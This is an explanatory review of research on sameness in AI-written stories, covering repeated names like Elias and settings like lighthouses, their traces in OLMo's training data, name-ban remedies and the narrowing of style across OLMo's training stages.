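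Giving the model a different persona each time doesn't solve the problem either. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from groups of people with ideas generated with GPT. In one task, the human groups scored 0.500 for diversity, while GPT scored 0.352 without a persona, 0.288 with random personas and 0.364 with expert personas. Personas may matter more in stories than in product ideas, but a new persona doesn't add as much variety as a new author would.

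### Whether different models write different stories

Using several models should increase variety if each one has its own habits. But if they all produce similar plots, a reader gets less variety than the number of models suggests, and the many-authors objection is weaker.

Two of the story results point towards convergence between models. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4's continuations to score 40 of Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while the gap between Llama and people was more than 6. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as likely as Llama itself to produce the events in Llama's stories. Thennal and Hatzel's figure of 91.1 per cent also comes from pairs of different models.

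Results for Chinese web fiction are more mixed. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, who broke folktales into 31 recurring plot functions, such as a villain's crime or the hero's departure. Their version has 34 functions, including some typical of web novels, such as the "golden finger", a special power or object that gives the hero an advantage.

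The researchers gave three Chinese models the same opening and had each continue it five times. Doubao's five continuations had almost identical structures, differing only in the fourth of seven steps. In each one, the scene opens, bad news arrives and a character learns something. Next comes a fight in three versions and a loss of memory in the other two. Then a helper or "golden finger" (a special advantage for the hero) appears, and the hero reacts and gains a new ability. DeepSeek-R1's continuations varied more, though all five included a victory or defeat. No two of Qwen3's had the same sequence of steps.

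Ma and colleagues say the three models' underlying logic is largely consistent, but their results show strong repetition only within Doubao, and the sequences differ noticeably between models. The researchers also had no human continuations of the same opening for comparison, which matters because the genre is so formulaic. In their own analysis of human web novels, at least 60 per cent of the sampled scenes followed the standard pattern for their type, such as a battle or a difficult task.

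They blame the repetition on a failure to understand plot functions. The best models identified only 36 per cent of the functions in their test, but the test consisted of two short passages. A model could also repeat a plot whether or not it could name the plot's parts. Tian and colleagues' explanation of GPT-4's film plots had the same weakness.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its missing baseline

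The best-known claim that models converge comes from shorter texts. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as for a motto or a product description. They had 25 models each answer 100 of these requests 50 times per request, then measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79 per cent of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

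Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the current version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues say that the unrelated pairs are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they found pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.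 That is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but the original comparison made it look much larger.

Embeddings are also an imprecise way to compare plots. Xu and colleagues had people judge whether 20 pairs of plot segments matched. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.50 with the human judgments, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's direct judgments.

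Schaeffer and colleagues measured repetition more clearly by labelling what each metaphor compared time to. It was a river in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models and 90.2 per cent of answers from the 43 original models, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People may also favour this metaphor, because they have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to check this with a small group of online workers, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers.

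They also tested five rewordings of the request, one of which asked the model to act as a poet known for startling images. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 34 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Better prompts may therefore spread a model's answers more evenly over the ideas it already produces, without adding many new ones.

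Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. In one test, participants list unusual uses for an object such as a fork, and in another they name ten unrelated words. Models from the same company may be alike because they share training data, so the main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer. Individually, the models' answers were at least as original as people's, but they were much more similar to one another than people's were. Asking the models to be more creative increased their variety slightly, but people's answers still varied more.

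This is the most direct answer to the many-authors objection, since each model here counts as one author. It doesn't settle the question for fiction, because Wenger and Kenett deliberately avoided stories. They worried that shared habits of phrasing would make the models' stories look more alike than their ideas were, a problem that short lists of words largely avoid. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. For stories by newer models, the closest evidence is Thennal and Hatzel's triplets, where annotators told to ignore style still nearly always matched one model's story with another's.

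## Elias the lighthouse keeper: tracing repeated names to training data

It is easier to check whether two stories both contain the word "lighthouse" than to judge whether their plots match. In spring 2026, Hamilton and Mimno used this simpler check to look for the source of models' repetition. They had four models write 20,000 stories, picked out the words that kept recurring, and searched for those words in one model's training data.

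### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. Each model answered each of five prompts 1,000 times. The prompts were slight variations on "Write a story" or "Tell me a story", some with a "please". These are small, cheap models, but Hamilton and Mimno say that larger models from the same families behave similarly.

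Another model extracted the characters' names, the settings and the occupations from every story, and a statistical test separated the eleven most common words from the rest. They were the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor; and one setting, the lighthouse. At least one of these words appears in 88.3 per cent of the stories. "Lighthouse" appears in 51.2 per cent, "keeper" in 48.1 per cent and "Elias" in 26.5 per cent. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

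The 88.3 per cent is high partly because the researchers chose the words for being common. The figures for single words are more informative. Among 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts, 235 mention a lighthouse and 50 mention an Elias, less than 0.1 per cent each. But those writers were responding to many different premises, and the study has no stories from people who were simply told to write one. People given that instruction might also fall back on stock material, though it seems very unlikely that half of them would choose a lighthouse.

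Some combination of "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper" appears in 66.6 per cent of the stories, a figure that also counts stories with a lighthouse and no Elias. Only about a quarter contain the name "Elias", so Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* (2026) was wrong to report that Elias the lighthouse keeper appears in two thirds of them.

The names also differ a great deal between models, as these rates per million words show.

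| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The four models share the lighthouse setting much more than they share a main character. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names but mentions lighthouses more than any other model.

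Prompts as bare as "Write a story" leave every choice to the model, so they probably show repetition at its worst. But models keep using the same names when prompts are more detailed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) gave models five elements to include in a fixed order, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still named 75 characters Elias in about 200 stories.

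### Searching OLMo's training data

OLMo is the only one of the four models whose training data outsiders can inspect. Hamilton and Mimno trained a classifier to find the fiction in that data, then compared that fiction with the models' stories and with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. The table gives rates per million words.

| Word | Stories by the four models | Contemporary novels | Fiction in pre-training data | Stories in post-training data |
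|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

Human fiction isn't the source of these rates. The models use "Elias" about 900 times as often as the novelists do, and the fiction in OLMo's pre-training data, which comes mostly from the web, has rates close to those in the novels. The post-training stories are a more likely source. "Elias" is about 20 times as common in them as in the novels, and "Elara", which hardly appears in the novels, is the most common of the three names there.

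The fairest comparison is with OLMo's stories, since OLMo is the only one of the four models known to have trained on this data, although Hamilton and Mimno think the others probably used the preference data in it too. Elara is the most common of the three names in both OLMo's stories and the post-training stories, followed by Elias and then Mara. With only three names, the match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if OLMo learned the names from the post-training stories. The lighthouse is harder to explain, because it is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in the novels, yet OLMo mentions it roughly 190 times as often as the post-training stories do.

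Some of that gap probably comes from the prompts. Many of the post-training stories were written for requests that specified particular characters, including fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Those characters already have names, which leaves little room for a name like Elara. When a user asks only for "a story", the model may draw mainly on the generic fiction in its training data, where the eleven words are more concentrated. A comparison with post-training stories from similarly open prompts would probably show a smaller gap.

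### A small share of stories that rises by stage

Only about 3,000 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words. The share of stories that do is higher in the data for the later stages.

| Training stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
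| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

This pattern fits the idea that preference tuning amplifies the lighthouse stories, but it describes the training data, not what OLMo wrote after each stage. The DPO figure is also incomplete, because DPO trains a model on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected stories, DPO wouldn't particularly push the model to write more of them. The reinforcement learning figure is also hard to interpret, because at that stage the model is trained through rewards for answers it writes itself, not by copying stories in the dataset.

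The rise may simply reflect different requests. About three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and roughly 3 per cent of those contain one of the words. Among stories from a set of exercises on following several instructions at once, the share is 20.4 per cent. These exercises often specify the form of an answer but leave its content open, so the writer has to invent the names.

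Testing whether the 3,000 stories matter would require retraining OLMo without them, which Hamilton and Mimno did not do. The closest experiment is about metaphors. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that taught it the format "X is a Y". None of the 30 concerned the topics they tested later, but for most of those topics the model still used one image more often than any other, such as a river for time.

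The researchers then added a single metaphor per topic to the training data and tested the model again. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of its answers, depending on the topic, compared with only 1 to 12 per cent for the sixth most common image. The model did not pick up a food image, such as "Time is a sandwich", from one example, but five to seven copies were enough.

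A few examples can therefore greatly strengthen a tendency that a base model already has, while a new tendency takes more repetition. If the same is true of stories, 3,000 examples could have a large effect on a model that already tended to write about lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished version of OLMo, so it is unknown whether its base model did.

### The safe-story conjecture

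Hamilton and Mimno were surprised that the post-training fiction includes, besides the fan fiction, a good deal of crude humour and adult content, which OLMo does not typically write. They conjecture that post-training steers models away from adult material and copyrighted characters, and so towards the "safest" stories in the data. A story about a lonely lighthouse keeper would be safe on both counts.

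In support of this, they found the highest share of stories with any of the eleven words, 22.8 per cent, in a dataset used for safety training. But that dataset contains only 101 stories, so 22.8 per cent is about 23 stories.

The conjecture could explain why OLMo doesn't write fan fiction when asked for a story, but the reason could also be that the prompt doesn't ask for fan fiction. The conjecture doesn't explain why models choose a lighthouse over a school or a farm, or Elias over Thomas, when all of these are equally safe.

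Models also converge on the same answer where safety cannot be the reason, such as when they are asked to name a tree. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, usually eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees and hammer 95 per cent of the tools. When the models could pick any word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity". The top answer was also the answer most common in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models were not just choosing the most common word. Safety training may still affect which stories a model tells, but models would probably repeat themselves without it.

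### Learning from other models' stories

Models may also pick up these habits from one another. Cole (2026), in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, quotes an email in which Hamilton compares the models to a family tree, because developers use the output of one model to train the next. GPT-3.5 is at the root, since it wrote the answers in WildChat. Of the million conversations in that collection, 166 contain the name Elias, and Hamilton says they already have the familiar lighthouse style. According to Hamilton, models trained on WildChat copied the style, and developers then used those models to produce more training data.

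OLMo learned from other models. To train its reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues took users' requests from WildChat and had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write new answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B answered the instruction-following exercises. The 166 GPT-3.5 conversations could therefore have influenced these answers only indirectly, through the models that wrote them.

The same is true of much of the preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of OLMo's DPO pairs have a preferred answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's answer is assumed to be better, so nobody compared the two. If Qwen3-32B names its heroines Elara more often than the smaller model does, this training will push OLMo towards the name, even if no reader has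 ever preferred it.

Even OLMo's base model was trained partly on text by other models. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data and worked-out reasoning, some of it by OpenAI models, during mid-training, a late phase of base training. Hamilton and Mimno give no figures for that phase. A habit already present in the base model could therefore have come from another model.

There is direct evidence that a default name can pass between models in this way. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models fine-tuned on text by Claude Sonnet kept using the name Dr Elena Rodriguez across five unrelated subjects, because Claude had used it for its standard invented expert. In an example from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a user asks for a spooky story about a lighthouse keeper without naming him, and the training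 answer begins with Elias tending his light.

Copying explains the similarities between models better than the differences, though. If today's models had all inherited their heroes from GPT-3.5, they should use the same names, but Elias is more common in Gemini's stories and Mara in GPT's. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for fictional experts and other characters, Claude models tended to use the name Elena Vasquez, often with a colleague called Marcus Chen. Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in up to 93 per cent of its answers, and GPT models tended to use Elara Voss. These names can also change quickly. Elena Vasquez appeared in 66 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's single-expert answers but only 6 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's, although each figure comes from just 30 prompts.

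GPT-3.5 is also a doubtful source for the name Elias. Its recurring names in Hamilton's 2024 study were Amara, Rachel and Mary, although the prompts specified the author's background, which may have affected the names. A rate of 166 conversations in a million is also weak evidence that the model favoured Elias. Copying could spread and strengthen a habit, but something else must determine which name each model repeats. All four models share the lighthouse, so it is more likely than Elias to have been inherited from a common source.

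Training on text from several models instead of one may not avoid the problem. Jiang and colleagues warn that this adds less variety than expected when the models already give similar answers. Model-written stories are also spreading online, where future models may learn from them. Brzozowski and Chung found 88 Amazon books under one pen name, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as recurring heroes. Such stories probably had little effect on Olmo 3, since the favourite names were still rare in its pre-training data.

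### Banning the favourite names

A user who is tired of Elias can tell the model not to use the name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested this and other remedies on 20 versions of models, which wrote 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Their main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name:

chance of a shared name = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names ÷ (N × (N − 1))

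Here c is the number of characters with a particular name and N is the total number of named characters. If 21 of 100 characters are called Elara and the others all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 420 ÷ 9,900, or about 4 per cent. Without any remedy, the models averaged 7.3 per cent. The table shows how common each model's most frequent name was on average, and how many characters in the English stories had a first name found in US records.

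| Method | Share of characters with the top name | Characters with a recorded first name |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Request to avoid clichéd names | 22.8% | 45.6% |
| Ban on the model's 20 favourite names | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Reviewer that rejects overused names | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 2.6% | 43.7% |

A general request to avoid clichés did not help. Banning specific names worked better, but each model then repeated new ones. Google's Gemma 3 replaced Tiber with Hemlock, Ministral 3 replaced Elias with Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but after it was given a list of banned names, it called 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine in about 200 stories.

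Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, since squeezing one part makes another swell, and conclude that bans merely displace the repetition. In their own data, however, the average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3 to about 1.6 per cent, so most of the repetition disappeared. The larger drawback was that the names became less natural, especially in German, where the share that were recorded first names fell from 42.7 to 8.7 per cent.

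In their own method, speculative naming, the model first writes a story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposes five sets of names and estimates a probability for each set. A program checks how often the model has used each name, both in its ordinary stories and in the current batch. The strict version picks the most probable set in which every name has stayed below 2 per cent of characters. If no set qualifies, it picks the one with the least-used names.

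This reduced the chance of a shared name by 95 per cent, to 0.4 per cent, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally. Most of the reduction came from the placeholders and the request for several sets of names, which lowered the chance by 89 per cent without any tracking. The method's lead over the reviewer, a second model that requests changes when a name is overused, depends on whether full names or first names are compared. The main results count Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. When only first names are compared, the chance of a match is 1.00 per cent for speculative naming and 1.08 per cent for the reviewer.

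Three readers, including the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In comparisons with ordinary stories, they found the names from speculative naming more natural in 6 of the 8 pairs where a majority agreed, but the ordinary stories more creative in 7 of the 10 where a majority agreed. Both results could easily be due to chance.

Changing the names doesn't make the plots more varied. The program inserts the names after the model has finished the story, so a hundred stories about lighthouse keepers would still be about lighthouse keepers, but the keepers would have different names.

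## One model followed through its training stages

Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished version of OLMo. *Narrative Flattening*, by Li and colleagues, compares the training stages, though it examines other features of the stories. Li and colleagues had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo continue the same human-written stories: the base model and the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage (RLVR).

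The stories came from *The New Yorker*, Tell Me a Story and StoryStar. The researchers cut each one at four points, after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences. Each checkpoint wrote five continuations from every cut at a temperature of 1.2, or about 67,000 in all. The researchers compared each continuation with the rest of the original story. Unlike in StoryScope, the human and model texts follow the same opening, with the same characters and troubles.

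### Topic jumps, emotions and style

The first measure describes how a story moves between topics. Software turns each sentence into an embedding and treats the distance to the next sentence as a topic jump. The unevenness of the jumps is then:

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

A story that spends six sentences on breakfast and then jumps to a funeral scores higher on unevenness than one that moves on by about the same amount with every sentence. In the *New Yorker* originals, the average jump is 1.133 and the standard deviation is 0.117, so the unevenness (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 0.10. The RLVR checkpoint's jumps are slightly larger on average but more alike, with an average of 1.167, a standard deviation of 0.095 and an unevenness of about 0.08.

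Li and colleagues compare two continuations of a story about snorkelling. In the human continuation, the narrator floats happily until a bell for lunch ends the swim. In the RLVR model's continuation, a shadow slides along the seabed and the narrator freezes. The human continuation has an unevenness of 0.42, and the model's has 0.11. The researchers chose this pair for its large gap. Many readers would find the model's continuation more tense, which shows that unevenness is not the same as suspense.

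The second measure is the share of sentences that express certain emotions. A classifier gives each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers group into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, while "surprise–curiosity" also includes confusion and realisation. Conflict here refers to tone, so a calmly narrated duel might not count.

For the third measure, another program produces embeddings that reflect how a sentence is written rather than what it is about. Averaging these over a continuation gives one point per continuation, and the variance of the points is the spread of style. The researchers also calculated how far the model's style is from the human one:

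style distance = average similarity among human sentences + average similarity among model sentences − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

The distance is about zero if the two groups have the same mix of styles.

Unevenness relates to flatness within a story, while the spread of style relates to sameness across stories. The emotion figures are harder to classify because more neutral sentences make a story more muted, but their share does not show how the emotion rises and falls.

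### Results for *The New Yorker*

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Difference from human | – | −8.0% | −15.1% | −22.2% | −22.2% |
| Conflict sentences | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise–curiosity sentences | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
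| Spread of style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style distance from human | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The checkpoint from RLVR, the final stage, is close to the DPO checkpoint on every measure, so nearly all the change happens during SFT and DPO.

To check that unevenness depends on sentence order, the researchers shuffled each continuation's sentences 200 times and recalculated its unevenness. Shuffling lowered the human figure by 0.023 and the RLVR figure by only 0.005. A shuffled human continuation is about as uneven as an RLVR continuation in its original order. More unevenness does not mean better fiction, though. Of the three human collections, the unedited stories on StoryStar score highest, at 0.110, and those in Tell Me a Story score lowest, at 0.098. The tuned model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories score below all three.

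Only some emotions became less common. Fear and nervousness rose from 8.0 per cent of sentences in the human text to 10.3 per cent at RLVR, and sadness and loss rose from 8.6 to 10.9 per cent. Warm emotions such as love, joy and gratitude fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.6 per cent. This pattern looks quite different from the cheerfulness of GPT-4's film plots. Fear probably matters more to suspense than annoyance does, so the fall in "conflict" is weak evidence that the stories became less suspenseful.

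The classifier is only moderately accurate. It agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on 66 per cent of 1,000 test sentences, sorted into conflict, surprise–curiosity, neutral and everything else. Li and colleagues argue that its errors can only make the gap look smaller because they affect human and model text alike. That is true only if the classifier makes the same errors on both. StoryScope found that models rarely name feelings, and a classifier that reads one sentence at a time could easily label "her hands went still" as neutral. If OLMo also rarely names feelings, some of its extra neutral sentences may convey feelings that the classifier missed.

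### The base model's excess of conflict

The base model's continuations of *New Yorker* stories have more than twice as many conflict sentences as the originals. Li and colleagues suggest that emotional genres are over-represented in web text. This may be testable, because Johnson, Ash and colleagues built classifiers that rate conflict and other narrative features and ran them on 13 million passages from an open training corpus (*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, 2026).

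But the excess of conflict appears only with stories from *The New Yorker*. When the base model continued stories from Tell Me a Story, 12.2 per cent of its sentences showed conflict, compared with 11.2 per cent in the originals. On StoryStar the figures were 9.7 and 9.9 per cent. If training on web text had caused the excess, it should appear in all three collections. The excess of surprise and curiosity does appear in all three, so web text may explain those emotions better.

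The base model's *New Yorker* continuations also have much longer sentences than the originals, averaging about 41 words compared with 16, and reach only about 60 per cent of the intended length. A very long sentence has more room for an angry phrase but still gets only one label. The temperature of 1.2 may have made the model ramble. Thennal and Hatzel left the smaller OLMo base model out of their comparison because its stories were incoherent. Li and colleagues withhold the *New Yorker* continuations for copyright reasons, so outsiders cannot check how many make sense.

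### How much the prompt changed

The base model also received a different prompt from the other checkpoints. It got only the opening of the story, while the tuned checkpoints got a chat-style request to continue the story to its conclusion, at a target length and in the same tone, style and voice. Both the training and the prompt therefore change between Base and SFT.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*. The researchers recalculated these on a matched set of stories, so they differ slightly from the main results, with a larger difference for the spread of style.

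| Measure | Human | Base, opening only | Base with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Conflict and surprise–curiosity | 41.0% | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Spread of style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

With the instruction, the base model's topic jumps are about as uneven as the human ones, so all of the loss of unevenness comes from post-training, about two thirds of it during SFT. The instruction explains only a small part of the change in emotion.

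For style, by contrast, the instruction alone reduced the base model's spread from three times the human level to 0.70 times, a much larger change than any later training stage made. The figure of six times human in the main results is also fragile because short continuations give noisier averages. When the researchers based every average on eight sentences, the base model's spread fell to 2.5 times human. With the instruction held constant, post-training cut the variety of OLMo's style by about half, from 0.70 to 0.37 times the human level, not by 90 per cent.

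On the two amateur collections, adding the instruction hardly changed the base model's spread of style, which was at or somewhat below the human level with or without it.

### Three kinds of fiction become one

The clearest result concerns the differences between the collections. The next table shows the combined share of conflict and surprise–curiosity sentences in each.

| Collection | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
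|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0% | 79.2% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Tell Me a Story | 26.5% | 44.9% | 24.3% | 20.3% | 19.5% |
| StoryStar | 23.2% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 18.4% | 17.3% |

In the human text, the highest and lowest collections are about 18 percentage points apart. In the base model's continuations, they are 46 points apart. SFT narrowed the gap to 12 points, less than in the human text, DPO narrowed it to about 4, and in the RLVR continuations it is about 3. The gap between the collections in the unevenness of topic jumps also shrank, by 62 per cent.

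The differences in style between collections almost disappeared. The largest style distance between two human collections is 0.61, but between the RLVR continuations of any two collections it is at most 0.01. The tuned checkpoints received at least 40 per cent of each story and an explicit instruction to keep its style, but they still wrote much the same prose after a *New Yorker* opening as after an amateur one.

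That prose is closer to the amateur stories. The style distance from Tell Me a Story fell from 0.088 at Base to 0.018 at RLVR, while the distance from StoryStar was small throughout. But the tuned model's style varied less than the amateurs' did. In the matched comparison, its spread was about half that of the human authors in Tell Me a Story and about a third that of the human authors on StoryStar.

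Comparing one model with many authors can exaggerate its sameness, so Li and colleagues also compared the model with itself. They measured how much style varied among the five continuations that each checkpoint wrote from the same opening. With the base model's variance set at 1, the figure was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RLVR. The base model's figure is uncertain because its continuations are short, but the SFT and DPO continuations are similar in length, so the drop of more than half between those two stages is good evidence that OLMo's stylistic range narrowed. The measure doesn't cover plot, which could still have varied among the continuations.

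### Whether tuning works like an editor

Li and colleagues raise the objection that post-training may merely do what an editor would do to the base model's messy drafts, which is to cut melodrama, smooth out jerky passages and make the style consistent. They give two replies.

They first reply that the tuned model overshoots, "ending farther from human affect than the base model was", but their figures for *The New Yorker* mostly contradict this.

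| Emotion | Base compared with human | RLVR compared with human |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 27 points too high | 12 points too low |
| Surprise–curiosity | 12 points too high | 8 points too low |
| Neutral | 16 points too low | 16 points too high |

The tuned model ends much closer than the base model to the human level of conflict, somewhat closer for surprise and curiosity, and about as far away for neutral sentences. Across all seven families of emotion, 38 per cent of the base model's sentences would need a different label to match the human mix, compared with 21 per cent of the RLVR checkpoint's.

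Over the training stages, the model's stories go from too much emotion to too little. The SFT checkpoint comes closest to the human mix, with only 12 per cent of its sentences needing a different label to match it. DPO then raises the figure to 20 per cent, apparently because it keeps reducing emotion after SFT.

The second reply is that professional editing produced *The New Yorker*, and post-training moves OLMo away from it. This is true of style, where the distance from the magazine rose from 0.25 to 0.52. Some of that increase comes from the base model, whose style, the researchers point out, was so scattered that it overlapped with human writing without closely resembling it. The unevenness of topic jumps also moved away from the magazine's level.

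The convergence between collections is probably a better argument against the editing view than either reply. A good editor works differently on a literary story and a light amateur one, but the tuned checkpoints gave both the same style. Readers would have to judge whether this makes the stories worse, and Li and colleagues did not ask any. They might not notice that topic jumps were 22 per cent less uneven, or they might like the calmer prose.

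### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The researchers repeated the comparison with three other models, using only a base version and a tuned version of each. The table gives the share of conflict and surprise–curiosity sentences in continuations of *New Yorker* stories. The human figures vary because the set of stories differed between models.

| Model | Human | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
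| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |
| OLMo 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% |

Tuning lowered the emotional intensity of all four models, but all except OLMo ended within about two points of the human level, and they stayed above it on the two amateur collections. OLMo's large drop below the human level is therefore not a general result of post-training. Someone who had studied only Qwen might conclude that tuning corrects a base model's excessive intensity.

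Other results carried over better. Topic jumps became more even in all nine combinations of model and collection, although Gemma's change on *The New Yorker* was tiny (0.096 to 0.095). All three tuned models also moved further from the magazine's style. But the spread of style fell in only five of the nine combinations and rose in the other four, three of which involved Llama. The three base models varied far less in style than OLMo's base model, and their spread on *The New Yorker* was less than half the human level.

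### What happens inside each stage

Each stage of OLMo's training changes many things at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them affected the fiction. Ettinger and colleagues started this version's SFT from a model already fine-tuned on worked-out reasoning, rather than from the base model. They then trained it on more than two million examples that included mathematics, code and software tool use as well as ordinary chat. The flatter prose could come from stories in that data, or from habits the model picked up from explanatory and technical writing.

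The DPO stage used about 260,000 prompts, and people did not choose the preferred answers. Some pairs set a larger model's answer against a smaller model's. For others, GPT-4.1 judged several answers and the worst became the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues also limited how much the two answers in the chat data differed in length, because preference data tends to favour longer answers. Any of these choices might affect a story's style, so the drop in variety after DPO is not direct evidence of what human readers prefer.

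The RLVR stage also included answers that a program cannot check. About 29 per cent of its prompts were general chat, and a language model scored the answers to those. In principle this could have changed the fiction directly, but the DPO and RLVR checkpoints were nearly the same.

Another system provides a little evidence about DPO. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) tested an existing method in which one model chooses writing instructions for another. They found that the method made patterns of suspense and humour less like those in human writing, and that removing its DPO stage partly reversed this effect. To find the cause in OLMo, researchers would have to retrain it several times, changing one part of the training each time.

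## Which training stage reduces variety, and whether quality should count

Li and colleagues followed one OLMo model through its training and found that its range of style narrowed most during DPO. Researchers who compared the same stages in other versions of OLMo disagree about whether SFT or DPO does more to make stories alike. Researchers also dispute whether tuning reduces variety in any sense that matters to users. Much of what a base model writes is unusable, and some researchers think that only usable stories should count toward variety.

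### Two assistants from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including writing stories from r/WritingPrompts premises. The Allen Institute had trained two kinds of assistant from the same base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data.

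Each version answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt. A distance of 0 would mean all 16 answers had the same meaning. On 500 story prompts, the base model scored 0.540. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each training stage.

| Assistant and task | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
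|---|---|---|---|
| Think, stories | 44% | 38% | 37% |
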